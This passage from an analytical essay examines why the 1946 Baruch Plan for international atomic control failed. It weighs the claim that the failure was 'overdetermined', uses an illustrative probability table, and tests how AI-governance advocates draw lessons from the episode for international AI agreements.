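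But Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement might quickly have broken down, because every kind of monitoring was difficult in practice and because a change in international relations, domestic politics or public opinion could have led either country to leave. The Soviet blockade of Berlin began in June 1948 and the Korean War in June 1950. Either event would have put an American president under great pressure to take back the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Even Oppenheimer, who had done more than anyone to design the system, had lost heart by the middle of 1947 and was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

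The Soviet Union already had a detailed description of the American bomb, and no treaty could have removed that knowledge. The scheme would also have had to survive the discovery that denaturing did not work for plutonium.

A treaty that collapsed after a few years might still have been worth having. It could have delayed the growth of both arsenals or established inspection practices that a later agreement could use. It could also have left one side more exposed than if that side had never signed. Anyone who argues that the plan would have "worked" needs to say how long it had to last.

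### How four uncertain premises combine

Suppose a reader finds each of the four premises fairly plausible. The conclusion may still be unlikely, because the chance that all four are true is the product of their separate chances:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

The figures in the table below are invented and only illustrate how the arithmetic works for readers with different views.

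| Premise | Doubtful reader | Middling reader | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baruch's terms caused the refusal | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 2. Stalin accepts the plan without them | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3. Washington offers it and the Senate ratifies | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 4. The agreement holds | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 0.15% | 2.8% | 22% |

The hopeful reader thinks every premise is at least as likely as not, yet still gets a total of little more than one chance in five. If a historian proved beyond doubt that Baruch's terms caused the refusal, the middling reader's first figure in the table would rise from 70 to 100 per cent, but the total only from 2.8 to 4 per cent. Much of the popular argument about Baruch's mistakes concerns this premise, which matters least to the result.

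This kind of sum can also give an answer that is too low if people multiply the figures without adjusting them. Each figure after the first has to assume that the earlier premises are true, and that can change it a great deal. Many senators distrusted Moscow in 1946, so a reader might put the chance of ratification at 20 per cent. But if Stalin had just agreed to let foreigners run his uranium mines, some of those senators would surely have reconsidered, and 50 per cent might be fairer.

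The table also covers only one route to an agreement, so a low figure for softer terms does not rule out the others. An approach to Stalin during the war would need a separate estimate, as would the smaller bargain Goldschmidt imagined, in which two nuclear powers kept limited arsenals.

### Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. If they are right, removing Baruch's terms would not have saved the plan, because any one of the other causes would still have stopped it.

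The causes they have in mind range from the problem of stages to confused policymaking. Clearer and better-informed policymaking, they conclude, would probably not have produced international control. They think only radically different circumstances might have done so, and they list five:

- The Soviet Union settles for a junior position in the world. Zubok speculates that this could have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.
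- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets are less expansionist or the Americans are more tolerant of their expansion.
- The two are equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes an even bargain easier to find.
- Policymakers look much further ahead, or worry far more about a nuclear arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by a preventive attack or by some other form of force.

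None of these is a change in the terms of the offer. The last is hardly an agreement at all.

The verdict seems right about softer terms, but "overdetermined" is a strong word. It means that each cause was sufficient alone, and some plainly were not. Muddled policymaking, for example, often doesn't stop governments from reaching agreements. Stalin's unwillingness comes closest to being sufficient alone. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that the causes were connected, and that the strategic obstacles tended to produce both the confused policymaking and the lack of support for control in the two countries. If one underlying problem produced the others, solving it might have removed several obstacles together.

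Their first circumstance is also less remote than the word "radically" suggests, because one man's death is a small event even if its effects are large. This partly defends Signore Galilei, since a small change to history might have mattered. But it would have been a different kind of change from rewriting a speech, and no American negotiator could have brought it about.

### Explanations in writing on AI

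Writers on AI usually give one reason for the plan's failure and then propose a remedy for it. If the plan failed for several reasons, fixing one might not have won agreement in 1946, and might not win agreement on AI.

Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that Moscow refused the plan because it was unfair, and the order of the plan's stages gives this some support. But the NPT, their example of success, was also unequal, and most of the world accepted it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, while the others agreed not to acquire any weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race.

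Unfairness alone therefore cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded. It probably matters most when the disadvantaged country has a good alternative. In 1946 the disadvantaged country was the Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb. By 1968 the Soviet Union was one of the powers the treaty favoured, and had worked with the United States to write it. Many of the countries the treaty disadvantaged had no realistic prospect of a bomb and some reason to fear that their neighbours would get one. India, Israel and Pakistan thought they had a better alternative and never signed.

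Boudreaux and colleagues also point to mutual vulnerability between the superpowers, which is the stronger part of their explanation and resembles the third of the five circumstances above. It implies that better wording would not have saved the plan, because only one country had the bomb in 1946. The warning about terms that lock in a lead is still sensible for an AI agreement, but even if a negotiator removed every such term, the country behind might still prefer to catch up.

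*Cold War to Code War* (2024), an article from ControlAI, a group campaigning for limits on powerful AI, takes the plan's failure to show how reluctant countries are to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. Soviet complaints in the UN Atomic Energy Commission fit this description well. The article also claims that giving up sovereignty in arms control is "largely symbolic", so a good agreement should make it less politically damaging. This does not fit 1946, when the Soviet Union had practical as well as symbolic reasons to refuse. It would have handed over its mines and revealed where its plants were to an international body whose other members mostly voted with the United States.

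ControlAI offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the two superpowers began in 1969, as a better model. Those agreements relied on "national technical means", such as each side's own satellites, and so needed less inspection on the ground. No such satellites existed in 1946. SALT also let both countries keep large arsenals, so it eased the problem of sovereignty mostly by requiring less of them. The article's proposed methods for AI, such as third-party audits and shared code repositories, are more intrusive than satellites, and an auditor inside a company's laboratory is more like the inspectors proposed in the 1940s.

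The article also says that the world drifted into mutual assured destruction because the plan was rejected. That is true only if acceptance was a real possibility and the treaty would have lasted, so the claim depends on the same premises.

Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI blames the treaty-making process for the original plan's failure and wants a constituent assembly instead. Such an assembly might have produced a better text than the UN Atomic Energy Commission did, but Stalin would still have had to let foreign staff into Soviet reactors, and the Senate would still have had to give up the American ones.

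### Does one failure show that control can never be agreed?

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that rivals will never accept international control of a powerful technology, because the United States made a generous offer when only it had the bomb, and the offer failed.

A single failure is weak evidence that such control can never work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader considers two views equally likely. The first is that such control is impossible, and the second is that attempts at it succeed half the time. After one failure, the reader should raise the probability of the first view from 50 to about 67 per cent. If the second view is instead that attempts succeed only one time in five, the same failure raises the probability of the first view only to about 56 per cent. Few advocates of controlling AI claim that success is likely,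 so the failure of 1946 should count only slightly against their view.

The case is also unusual in important ways. Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom. He had just won a catastrophic war against an invader, had good intelligence about the American bomb, and led a country whose economic system was incompatible with its rival's. Hatz cites Ord's observation that history provides no direct counterfactuals, and we cannot test how another Soviet leader would have acted in 1946.

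The case supports more limited conclusions. It refutes the idea that a shared danger will by itself bring rivals together, since officials on both sides knew what had happened to Hiroshima. It also shows how particular obstacles work, such as how domestic politics in the leading country can push its terms away from anything a rival might accept. These warnings are useful for AI even if the 1946 result was not typical.

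Later agreements are direct evidence against the claim that the Soviet Union would never agree. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which they destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their military bases. Because the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, Signore Galilei is too general in concluding that agreements are especially hard with dictatorships. A dictator can refuse an agreement that much of his government would accept, but he can also accept one without anything like the 64 Senate votes a US treaty could need in 1946. The difficulty that year was Stalin in particular, who was behind in developing the bomb and expected to catch up.

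The sceptics have a better argument if they claim only that the agreements that succeeded were weaker than the Baruch Plan. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, which were not the most foolproof. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants it does not own. No group of rival powers has yet given an international body ownership of a major weapons technology.

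Euratom, which six Western European countries founded by treaty in 1957, comes closest to being an exception. It legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear industries, though the companies that hold the material are free to use it. The six were allies who were also forming a common market, and the treaty did not cover material for weapons, so France could join and still test its first atomic bomb in 1960.
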